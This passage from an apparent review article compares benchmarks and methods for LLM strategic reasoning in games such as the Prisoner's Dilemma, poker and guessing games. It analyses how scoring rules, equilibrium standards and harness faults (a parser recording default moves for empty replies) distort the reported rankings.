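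*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) presents a war game in which two models fight on a partly hidden map, exchange messages and race to build a nuclear weapon. Ricci objects that most games in GameBench and GTBench hide nothing from the players and leave out diplomacy. To prevent contamination, Ricci keeps the game software private and uses a new random map for every match.

A win earns 3 points and a draw earns 1, and a model's score is its average points per match. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, played 54 matches in total. Most of the 105 possible pairs never met, and Ricci describes the ranking as preliminary. All 18 matches under the early rules ended in a nuclear victory, compared with 78% of the 36 played after the rules changed.

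### The same game in different suites

Two suites that include the same game can still rank models differently. In LLMArena's version of Undercover, GPT-4 won more games than any of the other 13 models. In LLMsPark's version, GPT-4 had the lowest score of the six models that could play. The tested model faced four copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo in LLMArena, while in LLMsPark different models played together in six-player games.

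Benchmarks sometimes use the same name for different games. The player who takes the last match in GTBench's Nim loses, but the player who takes the last stone in LLMsPark's Nim wins. Taboo is a cooperative guessing game in clembench, but another research group uses the name for a contest in which one player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word.

### Five methods for better play

Xu and colleagues proposed the **PGM-aware agent** in the same paper as MAgIC. They named it after probabilistic graphical models, diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Before each decision, the language model writes down how it sees the game, and then how the game probably looks to each of the other players. These notes go into the prompt for its next clue, vote or proposal.

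The method raised the area of the models' radar charts by 37% on average but their win rate by only 6.57 percentage points. The models won about 40% of the time without the method, so their win rate rose by about a sixth, which is a better measure of how much the method helped than the chart area.

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses an idea from behavioural economics, in which a level-1 player simply responds to the situation, a level-2 player responds to what level-1 players would do, and so on. The program prompts the language model, in a separate session for each opponent, to predict that opponent's next move, then gives these predictions to the model making the decision. With four opponents, a level-2 decision takes five calls to the model, and a level-3 decision takes 21, since each prediction now needs four predictions of its own.

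In one test game, five players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and the one closest to 80% of the average wins. If the others choose at random and average about 50, a good guess is 40. If the others have all worked that out and choose 40, a good guess is 32.

Each method played against four GPT-4 opponents that all used the same method, which was one of seven, including K-Level Reasoning itself. Averaged over the seven, K-Level Reasoning won 65% of rounds, and ordinary chain-of-thought was next with 42%. (The paper gives 32% for chain-of-thought, but the seven results in its table average 42%.) Ties apparently count as wins, because K-Level Reasoning won 52% of rounds against four copies of itself.

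In the Survival Auction Game, players bid for water during a ten-day drought. Players using K-Level Reasoning survived 9.0 days on average, and those using the next-best method survived 7.7.

More levels did not always help. A level-3 player did better than a level-2 player against level-2 opponents (60% against 52%), but slightly worse against opponents that answered directly (77% against 82%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is best to think one level deeper than the opponent, so the method's value depends on the opponents.

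**Explicit Policy Optimization (EPO).** *EPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to advise a larger one during conversations. At each turn, the adviser uses the goal and the conversation so far to suggest a strategy, which the larger model can follow or ignore. The adviser learns by trial and error in conversations between two advised models, with GPT-4o judging which suggestions mattered.

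One of the three tests is SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations in which each character has a private goal. The other two, a simulated online shop and a simulated household, contain no other player, so they test planning but not reasoning about what others will do.

Giving both characters the trained adviser raised GPT-4o's average goal score on the harder SOTOPIA situations from 6.27 to 7.78 out of 10. When only one character had an adviser, that character sometimes did worse than its partner, especially in competitive situations such as negotiations. The method seems to help two parties reach a good result together more than it helps one of them win.

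*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), a training method based on PPO. PPO is a standard algorithm that makes a model more likely to repeat actions that turned out well. FoPO adds a term that estimates how a change in the model will affect what its opponent learns next, and how that will affect the model in turn.

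The FoPO paper builds its own training data for two games. In Cooperative RSA, a speaker names one feature of a secret object per turn, and a listener has to identify the object as quickly as possible. A good listener also considers what the speaker chose not to mention. Competitive Taboo is a contest over a secret word. The paper also tests FoPO on γ-bench, an existing suite of multi-player games, and reports that FoPO clearly outperformed standard training methods there.

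**Solver-assisted poker.** Dai and colleagues, whose poker experiments showed models failing to act on their own reasoning, also gave a model access to a solver. The solver calculates near-equilibrium play, so the model doesn't have to work out the probabilities itself.

| Method | Games | Opponents or partners | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGM-aware agent | MAgIC's five scenarios | GPT-4 without the method | The same models without the method |
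| K-Level Reasoning | Guessing 0.8 of the average, Survival Auction, GTBench's Negotiation, SOTOPIA | GPT-4 with various prompts; in SOTOPIA, plain GPT-4o | Direct answers, chain-of-thought and four other prompting methods |
| EPO | SOTOPIA, an online shop, a household | In SOTOPIA, the same model with the same adviser; none in the other two | Plain prompts, reasoning before acting, two trained dialogue planners, other advisers |
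| FoPO | Cooperative RSA, Competitive Taboo, γ-bench | Copies of itself in training | Examples in the prompt and three other training algorithms |
| Solver-assisted poker | Leduc Hold'em, Limit Texas Hold'em | Conventional poker programs | Language models without a solver |

### Which of these methods can be ranked

No two of these five methods have been tested on the same game against the same opponent. The results in each paper support ranking its method against its own baselines, but they do not show which of the five is best.

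K-Level Reasoning and EPO come closest to a fair comparison because both papers report overall scores on the hard SOTOPIA situations. The overall score averages seven ratings on different scales and has a maximum of about 5.7.

| | K-Level Reasoning | EPO |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | GPT-4o without the method | The same model with the same adviser |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without → with the method | 2.98 → 3.52 | 2.49 → 3.41 |
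| GPT-4o, without → with the method | 3.51 → 3.59 | 3.42 → 3.58 |

With Llama-3.1-70B, K-Level Reasoning has the higher final score, but EPO has the larger gain. Without either method, the model scored 2.98 in the K-Level Reasoning paper and 2.49 in the EPO paper, a difference nearly as large as K-Level Reasoning's improvement. Part of the reason is that Llama talked to GPT-4o in one experiment and to another copy of Llama in the other. When GPT-4o is the model tested, the final scores are nearly equal, and Zhang and colleagues say their gain is not statistically significant.

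Wang, Li and colleagues write that EPO exceeds the previous state of the art on SOTOPIA. However, their table does not include K-Level Reasoning as a baseline, and comparing their results with scores copied from another paper would mix the effect of the method with those of the partner and the judge.

K-Level Reasoning also uses GTBench's Negotiation game, with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues' method won 59% of games on average, but its opponents were GPT-4 with various prompts, whereas GTBench's fixed opponent was GPT-3.5-turbo. They also counted wins instead of total rewards. Their result therefore can't be compared with GTBench's chain-of-thought results.

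### Reasons to build a new game

Purpose-built games have advantages. Wang, Duan and colleagues avoided chess and poker because success in them depends heavily on specialist knowledge, so an improvement might come from better chess knowledge rather than better reasoning about the opponent. They wanted one purely cooperative game and one purely competitive game, both easy enough for a model to learn and hard enough to leave room for improvement. They also needed training data, which most existing suites don't contain.

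A specialized design can also isolate a cause. The paired positions in LudoBench are identical except for the story, so a systematic change in the model's moves must come from the story. The guessing game similarly isolates depth of reasoning, since a player's number is a good indication of how many steps ahead it was thinking. A general suite of board games would not show either effect so clearly.

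New games also limit contamination. TMGBench's stories, GameBench's obscure games and Age of LLM's random maps all make it harder for a model to succeed by recall, but this protection weakens once the games are public. Costarelli and colleagues took no steps to keep theirs out of future training data. Ricci's private software should stay protected for longer, but keeping it private makes the results harder for others to check.

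The main drawback is that researchers can choose, even unintentionally, a game that suits their method. Economists used the guessing game to study levels of reasoning long before K-Level Reasoning existed, so a program that reasons in levels ought to do well at it. Its success there shows that it works as intended, but the smaller gain in Negotiation, where it won 59% of games compared with 54% for ordinary chain-of-thought, is better evidence of how much it helps in a game that wasn't designed around levels of reasoning.

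## What counts as good play, and why benchmarks disagree

Good play in Connect-4 means winning, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player can try to maximize its own total, its lead over the other player, or the players' combined total. Each goal calls for different moves. MAgIC, GTBench and the newer GT-HarmBench all include the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each rewards something different.

### Fifteen rounds against tit-for-tat

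Suppose a model plays 15 rounds against tit-for-tat, the copycat program from GTBench, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Over 15 rounds against tit-for-tat, a model that always cooperates earns 3 points per round, or 45 in total, and so does tit-for-tat. A model that always defects earns 5 in the first round while tit-for-tat earns 0. Tit-for-tat then defects too, and both earn 1 in each of the other 14 rounds. The defector finishes with 19 points and tit-for-tat with 14.

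The table adds two more strategies. The regret column adds up GTBench's values for each round.

| Strategy against tit-for-tat | Own points | Tit-for-tat's points | NRA | GTBench regret | Rounds defected | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 45 | 45 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Cooperate for 14 rounds, then defect | 47 | 42 | 0.06 | 28 | 1 | 14 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 40 | 35 | 0.07 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
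| Always defect | 19 | 14 | 0.15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

A player can earn at most 47 points against tit-for-tat, by defecting only in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. Always defecting earns less than half as much, yet it ranks first on NRA (GTBench's relative score), regret and the number of defections, while always cooperating ranks last on all three.

NRA is 0 when both players always cooperate (45 points each) and when both always defect (15 each), as it is for any even split in Negotiation. For the same lead, NRA is also higher when the players earn less in total. All three strategies that defect finish 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat, but the constant defector's NRA is almost three times the last-round defector's, because the two players earned 33 points in total instead of 89.

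GTBench calculates regret for each round separately, as if the opponent's later moves would have been the same whatever the model did. But tit-for-tat copies the model's previous move, so its later moves do depend on what the model did. Over a whole match against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation scores 2 points below the best possible result, and constant defection scores 28 below.

### How GTBench and MAgIC score betrayal

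GPT-4 had more regret than CodeLlama in GTBench because it stayed silent more often. Duan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training may have made it put more weight on morality or on the two players' combined reward. If so, its higher regret came from having different goals, but the benchmark scored it as less skill.

The regret values also don't match the prison sentences in the prompt. If both players stay silent, each serves one year, but a player who testifies against a silent partner goes free, so the regret for silence is one year. Against a partner who testifies, silence means three years instead of two, so the regret is again one year. GTBench assigns a regret of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Correcting this would not put GPT-4 ahead, since each silent round would still have a regret of 1 and each round of testifying 0.

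Duan and colleagues classify one of GPT-4's mistakes in this game as overconfidence. Both players had stayed silent in the previous round, and GPT-4 stayed silent again, expecting its partner to do the same. The partner was probably playing tit-for-tat, in which case it would have stayed silent and GPT-4's prediction was correct. But GPT-4 missed that testifying would have earned it more in that round.

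Duan and colleagues also measured the sum of both players' payoffs. It rose over the rounds of the repeated game, which they took as evidence that models use the history to adjust their strategies. Cooperation therefore counts as progress in this analysis and as regret in another of theirs.

In *MAgÏC*, the Rationality score rises with every betrayal. Xu and colleagues describe rationality as making decisions that maximize a player's own outcome, but in their results, winning more games did not always mean earning more points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 with the added notes of the PGM-aware agent won 76.2% of its games and averaged 10.6 points, while GPT-3.5-turbo with the same notes won 52.4% and averaged 11.6. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 made the more rational decisions.

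Their conclusion makes sense if the goal is to finish first, which the rules of their game reward. A defector never earns less in a round than another player at the table, so a player who always defects can't finish behind any of them. The conclusion makes less sense if the points themselves matter, as they would if they stood for money or years in prison.

### Known and unknown last rounds

MAgIC's players know that the game lasts five rounds, and game theory gives a reason to defect throughout a game with a known end. The argument is called backward induction because it starts from the last round. In a 15-round game it goes as follows:

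1. In round 15, no later round remains in which the other player could reward or punish anything. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so both defect.
2. In round 14, both players know that they will defect in round 15 anyway. Cooperating now can't buy cooperation later, so both defect again.
3. The same reasoning applies to round 13, and so on back to round 1.

Two players who both reason this way earn 15 points each instead of 45. Every Nash equilibrium of the 15-round game leads to defection in all 15 rounds, so the equilibrium standard supports MAgIC's scoring.

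The argument works only if each player is sure the other will follow it too. A tit-for-tat player does not follow it, and the best reply to such a player is to cooperate for 14 rounds. A model that expects its opponent to reciprocate, even for a while, has good reason to cooperate early on.

If the players don't know which round is the last, backward induction has nowhere to start. Suppose that after every round the match continues with probability δ. Against tit-for-tat, a player can expect to earn:

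- 3 / (1 − δ) by always cooperating
- 5 + δ / (1 − δ) by always defecting
- 5 / (1 − δ²) by alternating, defecting first

Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when δ is at least 1/2, and at least as well as alternating when δ is at least 2/3. No other strategy does better than the best of these three. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3, so that the match lasts at least three rounds on average. If δ is 14/15, the average match lasts 15 rounds, and the expected totals against tit-for-tat are 45 for always cooperating and 19 for always defecting.

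Mutual defection is also an equilibrium for every value of δ. So when players don't know when the game will end, a benchmark can't use equilibrium alone to decide whether cooperation or defection is correct.

GTBench's prompt for this game lists the earlier rounds but doesn't include the number remaining. If a model expects the match to continue, staying silent can count as good play by the equilibrium standard, though it worsens the model's regret score.

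### GT-HarmBench and the best joint outcome

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts an outcome as a success if it gives the players the highest combined payoff. Its scenarios come from a public catalogue of AI risks with 1,612 entries. GPT-5.1 selected the entries that involve several parties with conflicting or shared interests, wrote each one up as a two-player game, and filtered the results for realism and correct structure. This left 1,535 scenarios, 490 of them Prisoner's Dilemmas.

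In one of these, two rival defence ministers each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons (cooperating) or speed up their deployment (defecting). Grok 4.1 Fast defected and Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated.

The model gets each side's version of the story separately and chooses an action for that side, so it effectively plays one round against itself. Fifteen models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of all scenarios and 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

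Cobben and colleagues also scored the same choices by whether they formed a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both sides defected. Ranking the 15 models by this measure almost exactly reverses their ranking by joint payoff. They then repeated the test without the stories, showing only the payoffs and neutral action labels. The table gives the percentage of the 490 games in which both sides cooperated or both defected.

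| Model | Story: both cooperate | Story: both defect | Payoffs only: both cooperate | Payoffs only: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 6 | 8 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 5 | 29 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 21 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 53 | 0 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 91 | 0 | 100 |

In the remaining games, the two sides chose differently or the model gave no usable answer.

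When given only the payoffs, four of these six models defected in practically every game. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast, which were at opposite ends of the table when the games came with stories, became indistinguishable. Claude can evidently find the equilibrium, so it did not cooperate in the stories for lack of seeing it. The stories also mention harm to people outside the game, which the two players' payoffs may not fully capture, and a model that cares about those people has a reason to cooperate.

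The joint-payoff score doesn't measure strategic reasoning either. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, cooperated with itself in 77% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, more often than GPT-5.2. In a separate test, it correctly named the type of game only 11% of the time. A model can get a high score by choosing the option that sounds more responsible.

Cooperation also does less well with other partners. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 44 percentage points on average. Its choices were the same, but many of its partners defected. In the 15-round game, a model that always cooperates earns 0 points against a constant defector, which earns 75. Tit-for-tat earns 14 to 19 against the same opponent.

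Another experiment shows how sensible individual choices can lead to a bad joint outcome. In Chicken, two players head for a collision. Each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. Cobben and colleagues added a contract or a message to the prompt to help the players coordinate. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, which is the best reply. Since both sides reasoned this way, crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked much better across the six types of game, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points.

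### The case for and against equilibrium

Equilibrium is the only standard that lets researchers measure a model's play without choosing an opponent and compare the result with one from another laboratory. They can do this in Kuhn poker because equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, so they can measure how far the model's play is from equilibrium.

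An equilibrium standard also depends less on the exact payoffs than a joint-payoff standard does. In Chicken, the equilibria in which each player always takes the same action depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes. When Cobben and colleagues randomly redrew the payoffs in their scenarios but kept those rankings, the best joint outcome in Chicken changed in 67% of the draws. It never changed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there they also required mutual cooperation to earn more in total than one-sided defection.

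The main drawback of rewarding only equilibrium play is that it is often not the best reply to a weak opponent. If an opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy wins a third of the rounds and loses a third on average, while paper wins all of them. A benchmark that rewards only equilibrium play would give a lower score to a model that always played paper against this opponent.

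With more than two players, equilibrium play can lose. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) uses a version of the guessing game in which 11 players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If ten players choose 33 and one chooses 0, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the players who chose 33 win. The eleventh player would have won with any whole number from 8 to 32.

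Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, raise two further objections to using equilibrium as the standard. They argue that it describes an outcome and reveals little about how a player reached it, and that it assumes perfect rationality, which is circular when the purpose is to test whether a model is rational. The first objection is sound, because a model can reach the equilibrium by recalling it, and two models that both miss it may have reasoned to very different depths. The second is weaker. Researchers can compare a model with a perfectly rational player without assuming that the model is one, just as an examiner can mark against an answer key without assuming that the student knows the answers.

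For matches between models, a simpler alternative is to estimate how the opponent plays and measure how close a model comes to the best reply. Shadarevian and colleagues did this with their written strategy programs. The method works only if researchers can compute the best reply, and the result holds only for that opponent.

### Level-k reasoning

Kader and Lee estimate how many steps of reasoning a model's choice implies. They use the level-k model, the idea behind K-Level Reasoning, and start from a level-0 player who chooses at random. If the target in the guessing game is p times the average, a level-k player chooses

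l_k = 50 · p^k

For p = 2/3, this gives 33 at level 1, 22 at level 2, 15 at level 3 and 10 at level 4, and the numbers approach the equilibrium of 0.

They also fit a second model, the cognitive hierarchy, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower steps. The mixture depends on τ, the average number of steps in the population. Out of all players, the share who use j steps is

f(j) = e^(−τ) · τ^j / j!

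A player at step k considers only the steps below k and rescales their shares to add up to 1. With τ = 1.5, a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Their average choice would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the step-2 player chooses two-thirds of that, about 27.

Kader and Lee asked six models for 100 separate answers to each version of the game and found the value of τ that best fits each set. They used data from earlier experiments to estimate τ for people. In a second game, two players each try to guess a multiple of the other's guess, and their multiples and permitted ranges can differ.

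| Player | Two-thirds of the average | Four-thirds of the average | Two-player guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | not tested |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

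GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not play the second game because they failed nearly every preliminary question about the best reply. Some of the estimates are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for Claude 4 Sonnet in the first column runs from 0.00 to 4.23.

The second column suggests that the first one overstates the models' abilities. When the target is four-thirds of the average, the reasoning goes upwards, towards an equilibrium of 100, and takes fewer steps. Every model did far worse on this version. Kader and Lee think the models' training data included many versions where the numbers go down and few where they go up.

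The models did learn from feedback. When Kader and Lee had groups of 11 copies of the same model play ten rounds and told them the average after each round, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to the equilibrium in both versions.

Kader and Lee treat more steps as better reasoning, but a deeper reasoner can earn less. In their third game, for example, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A level-0 player asks for the safe 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. Against an opponent who asks for 20, the level-1 player earns 39 and the level-3 player earns 17. People averaged just over three steps in this game, while o1 mostly chose at random or stayed at the lowest levels, although it led in the other two games.

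### Quantal response

Level-k reasoning sorts players by depth, but even a player who knows the best move doesn't always choose it. Quantal response models allow for this by making a better action more likely, not certain. If U(a) is the payoff a player expects from action a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / (sum of e^(λU(b)) over all actions b)

The number λ measures precision. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1.5, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random. If λ is 1, it defects 82% of the time, and if λ is 3, 99% of the time. Players in this model make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff.

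Jia and colleagues combine this formula with the cognitive hierarchy in a model called truncated quantal response equilibrium. A player at level k has the precision λ = γ · k, where γ depends on the game. They estimate τ and γ separately for every game, so that a confusing game doesn't lower the estimate of a model's depth of reasoning. They tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 runs each. These are the values of τ for five of the models in the basic version of three types of game.

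| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Granite 3.1 3B | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 |

Across the 13 games, o3-mini led or tied for the lead in seven, DeepSeek-R1 in five and o1 in four. Some of these ties probably come from a ceiling in the method. In one game with hidden information, six models have exactly the same estimate, 4.225, which suggests they all gave the best answer nearly every time.

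Chain-of-thought prompting changed the estimates in both directions. Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game and fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperative one. Some models' estimates also changed when the prompt gave them a personal background. GPT-4o, for example, showed deeper reasoning when assigned a female persona than a male one. Jia and colleagues treat this effect of personas as a bias, and it also gives reason to doubt that τ measures a stable ability.

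The mixed-motive column is also hard to interpret because it includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the quantal response formula assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. A level-0 player cooperates half the time and every higher level prefers to defect, so no mix of levels can produce cooperation in more than half of the games. The closest fit for a model that always cooperates is therefore random choice. The low estimate for o1 may reflect a decision to cooperate rather than an inability to reason, and we can't tell which from τ alone.

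## Prompts, answer parsers and token limits

Win rates, regret and estimates of reasoning depth are calculated as if the model chose every recorded move, but sometimes the harness determines the move instead. A token limit can cut off a model's answer, a parser can record a move the model never made, and the wording of a prompt can change how a model plays.

The best-documented case is the benchmark in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), which aimed to measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want and intend. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran 1,855 games with seven models, including self-play, and used the quantal response formula to estimate how closely each model's choices followed the payoffs. After publishing the results in March 2026, they checked them against the models' raw replies and withdrew most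 of the main findings in a second version.

### How empty replies became moves

In the benchmark's bluffing game, Strategic Claim, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 in each of ten rounds. Each player claims a number, which may be higher than their secret number, and sets a threshold above which they will challenge the other player's claim. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points, and the other player gains 2.

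The failure happened in four steps:

1. The harness allowed 1,024 tokens per reply. For models that reason before they answer, the hidden reasoning counted towards this limit.
2. Some models used up the limit while still reasoning, so their replies came back empty or cut off.
3. The parser found no move in the reply. Instead of reporting an error, it recorded a fixed move.
4. The game continued, and the analysis treated the fixed move as the model's choice.

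GTBench has the same limit, which newer models that reason at length can exceed several times over.

The benchmark had four other games: a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, a sealed-bid auction, a game in which two players try to name the same word, and Text-Dixit, in which one player gives clues to a surreal scene. The table shows the percentage of moves in each game that matched the model's actual answer.

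| Model | Strategic Claim | Prisoner's Dilemma | Text-Dixit | Auction | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.5 | 21.7 | 14.0 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.5 | 77.4 | 35.3 | did not play | 18.0 |
| The other four models | 99.9–100 | 100 | 100 | 88.9–100 | 99.8–100 |

In Strategic Claim, 29.7% of all rows (one player's move in one round) were defaults. Of Kimi K2's 1,280 rows, 1,274 were defaults.

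The parser had a different default for each game, so the same missing answer looked like a different kind of player each time.

| Game | Recorded move | What it looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | Claim 1, challenge claims of 5 or more | A player who never bluffs and usually loses |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | A ruthless player who wins |
| Auction | Bid half the item's value | A perfect equilibrium bidder |
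| Same word | Stray text from the reply, such as "word" | A player making odd but real guesses |

The prompt for Strategic Claim forbade claims below the secret number, but the game software did not enforce the rule. Forbidden claims appeared in 25.9% of rows, which was a warning sign because nearly all of them were the parser's default of 1.

### Ratings built on missing answers

Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini were easy opponents in Strategic Claim. The default player always claims 1, so it loses most comparisons, and its threshold of 5 makes it challenge honest claims of 5 and 6. Over ten rounds against an opponent who always told the truth and never challenged, the default player would score about −5 points on average and the opponent about 33.

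In the first version, Kimi K2 had an Elo rating of 1187 in this game and GPT-5-mini had 1258. All models started at 1500, and the points these two lost went to the other five. Claude Haiku 4.5 led with 1687 and DeepSeek V3 had 1680, but both gained some of their points by beating opponents that had not answered.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fault helped Kimi K2. It was recorded as defecting whenever it failed to answer, while the models that did answer cooperated 85% to 99.5% of the time. Every other model lost every game against it. Kimi K2's rating rose to 1886, 320 points above the next model's. Pechon-Elkins and Chun at first credited it with strategic timing because its recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% during the match, but it was probably just running out of tokens more often. Across all models, the share of empty replies rose from 5% in the first two rounds to 15% in rounds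 9 and 10, and most of the empty replies were Kimi K2's.

### The wrong equilibrium target

The first version's main evidence of strategic reasoning was that the models' bluffing settled near the equilibrium rate. The first version gave that rate as 0.340 for players with a secret number of 3 or lower. By rounds 9 and 10, these players bluffed at a rate of 0.353, within 4% of that figure.

The target came from written rules that differed from the game the software ran. Under the written rules, an honest claim earned its own value, an unchallenged bluff earned the claimed number plus 2 points, and catching a bluff earned 3 points. In the game the models played, players never received the claimed number as points, and catching a bluff earned 4.

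The size of that reward affects how much bluffing an equilibrium can contain. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, a player who challenges it gains on average

4p − 2(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 1/3. With a reward of 3, it would be zero when p is 2/5. In equilibrium, players bluff just often enough that a challenge neither gains nor loses anything on average.

In the exact equilibrium of the implemented game, players bluff whenever they have a 1 or 2 and never otherwise. A player with a 1, for example, claims 6 half the time. The probability of a bluffed claim of 6 is therefore 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and the probability of an honest one is 1/6, so one in three claims of 6 is a bluff, as the formula requires.

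The correct rate for players with a 3 or lower is therefore (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. The bluff rate across all six numbers is 2/6, or 1/3. This is close to the old target of 0.340, but that target was supposed to describe only players with low numbers.

The apparent match came from errors in both the target and the models' measured bluffing rate. The measured rate was too low because the parser's default for empty replies counted as an honest claim. In the second version's recount of rounds 9 and 10, players with low numbers made 806 recorded claims, of which about 277 (34.4%) were bluffs. Only 538 of those claims came from non-empty replies, and 277 out of 538 is 51.5%, which is about the rate a coin toss would give and well below 2/3.

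Some models had overall bluff rates close to 2/3, but they did not follow the equilibrium pattern. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, although a player in equilibrium never bluffs with a 3. In held-out games, a fixed bluff rate for each language model predicted its choices at least as well as every game-theoretic model Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried.

They also withdrew or corrected several other findings:

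- **A trade-off between abilities.** Ratings in Text-Dixit and Strategic Claim had a correlation of −0.95, which the first version explained as a trade-off between empathy and adversarial reasoning. Only four models had enough valid moves in both games. Their correlation is −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85, so the data cannot answer the question.
- **Kimi K2's rationality.** Kimi K2 was the only model with a measurable λ (1.10) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first version suggested that its step-by-step reasoning might be the reason, but the estimate described the parser.
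- **Comparison with people.** The first version compared the models' λ with estimates for human players. The second drops the comparison.
- **Irrational cooperation.** The first version treated cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a departure from equilibrium because players supposedly knew the maximum number of rounds. The prompt showed only the current round number, so the argument from the last round backwards did not apply.
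- **Equal skill at naming the same word.** All models had a rating of exactly 1500, which the first version took to mean that the game was trivial for them. Both players always received the same score, so every game counted as a draw and no rating could change. The models that did answer also found the game very easy, and pairs matched in 99.6% of the games without invalid moves.

### How the wording changed the bluffing

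Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had two models play Strategic Claim against copies of themselves, using different descriptions of the game. In the first version, Claude Haiku's bluff rate fell from 0.59 to exactly 0 when a formal or minimal description replaced the original. They concluded that the wording could switch strategic behaviour on or off.

The zeros came from another software fault. The games with new wording lacked a data field that the analysis program needed, and the program reported a rate of 0 when it found no data. In the raw records, Claude Haiku's bluff rate stayed near 0.59, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.08 to about 0.65 under a plainer description.

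GPT-4o-mini hardly ever bluffed with the original prompt, but with the plainer one it bluffed at almost exactly the equilibrium rate of 2/3. A benchmark that used only one of these prompts would have led to a confident but misleading conclusion about the model. Each model played only ten games with each prompt, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance could hardly explain an eightfold increase.

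Large effects of this kind also occur outside games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved accuracy on standard benchmarks by more than 76 percentage points.

### Position hints in LLMArena

Chen and colleagues tested how much the models in LLMArena relied on help in the prompt. Their prompts for Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect-4 give the board as text and list the available moves as hints. Seven models played 100 games of each against copies of themselves, then another 100 without the hints. The table shows the percentages with and without hints.

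| Model | Tic-Tac-Toe: illegal moves | Tic-Tac-Toe: wins | Connect-4: illegal moves | Connect-4: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 → 0 | 69 → 31 | 25 → 75 | 31 → 0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37 → 38 | 22 → 17 | 21 → 24 | 51 → 42 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0 → 100 | 56 → 0 | 0 → 100 | 56 → 0 |
| Qwen-72B | 0 → 99 | 56 → 0 | 0 → 42 | 61 → 18 |
| Qwen-14B | 0 → 100 | 56 → 0 | 3 → 63 | 54 → 22 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 4 → 92 | 55 → 2 | 0 → 63 | 64 → 11 |
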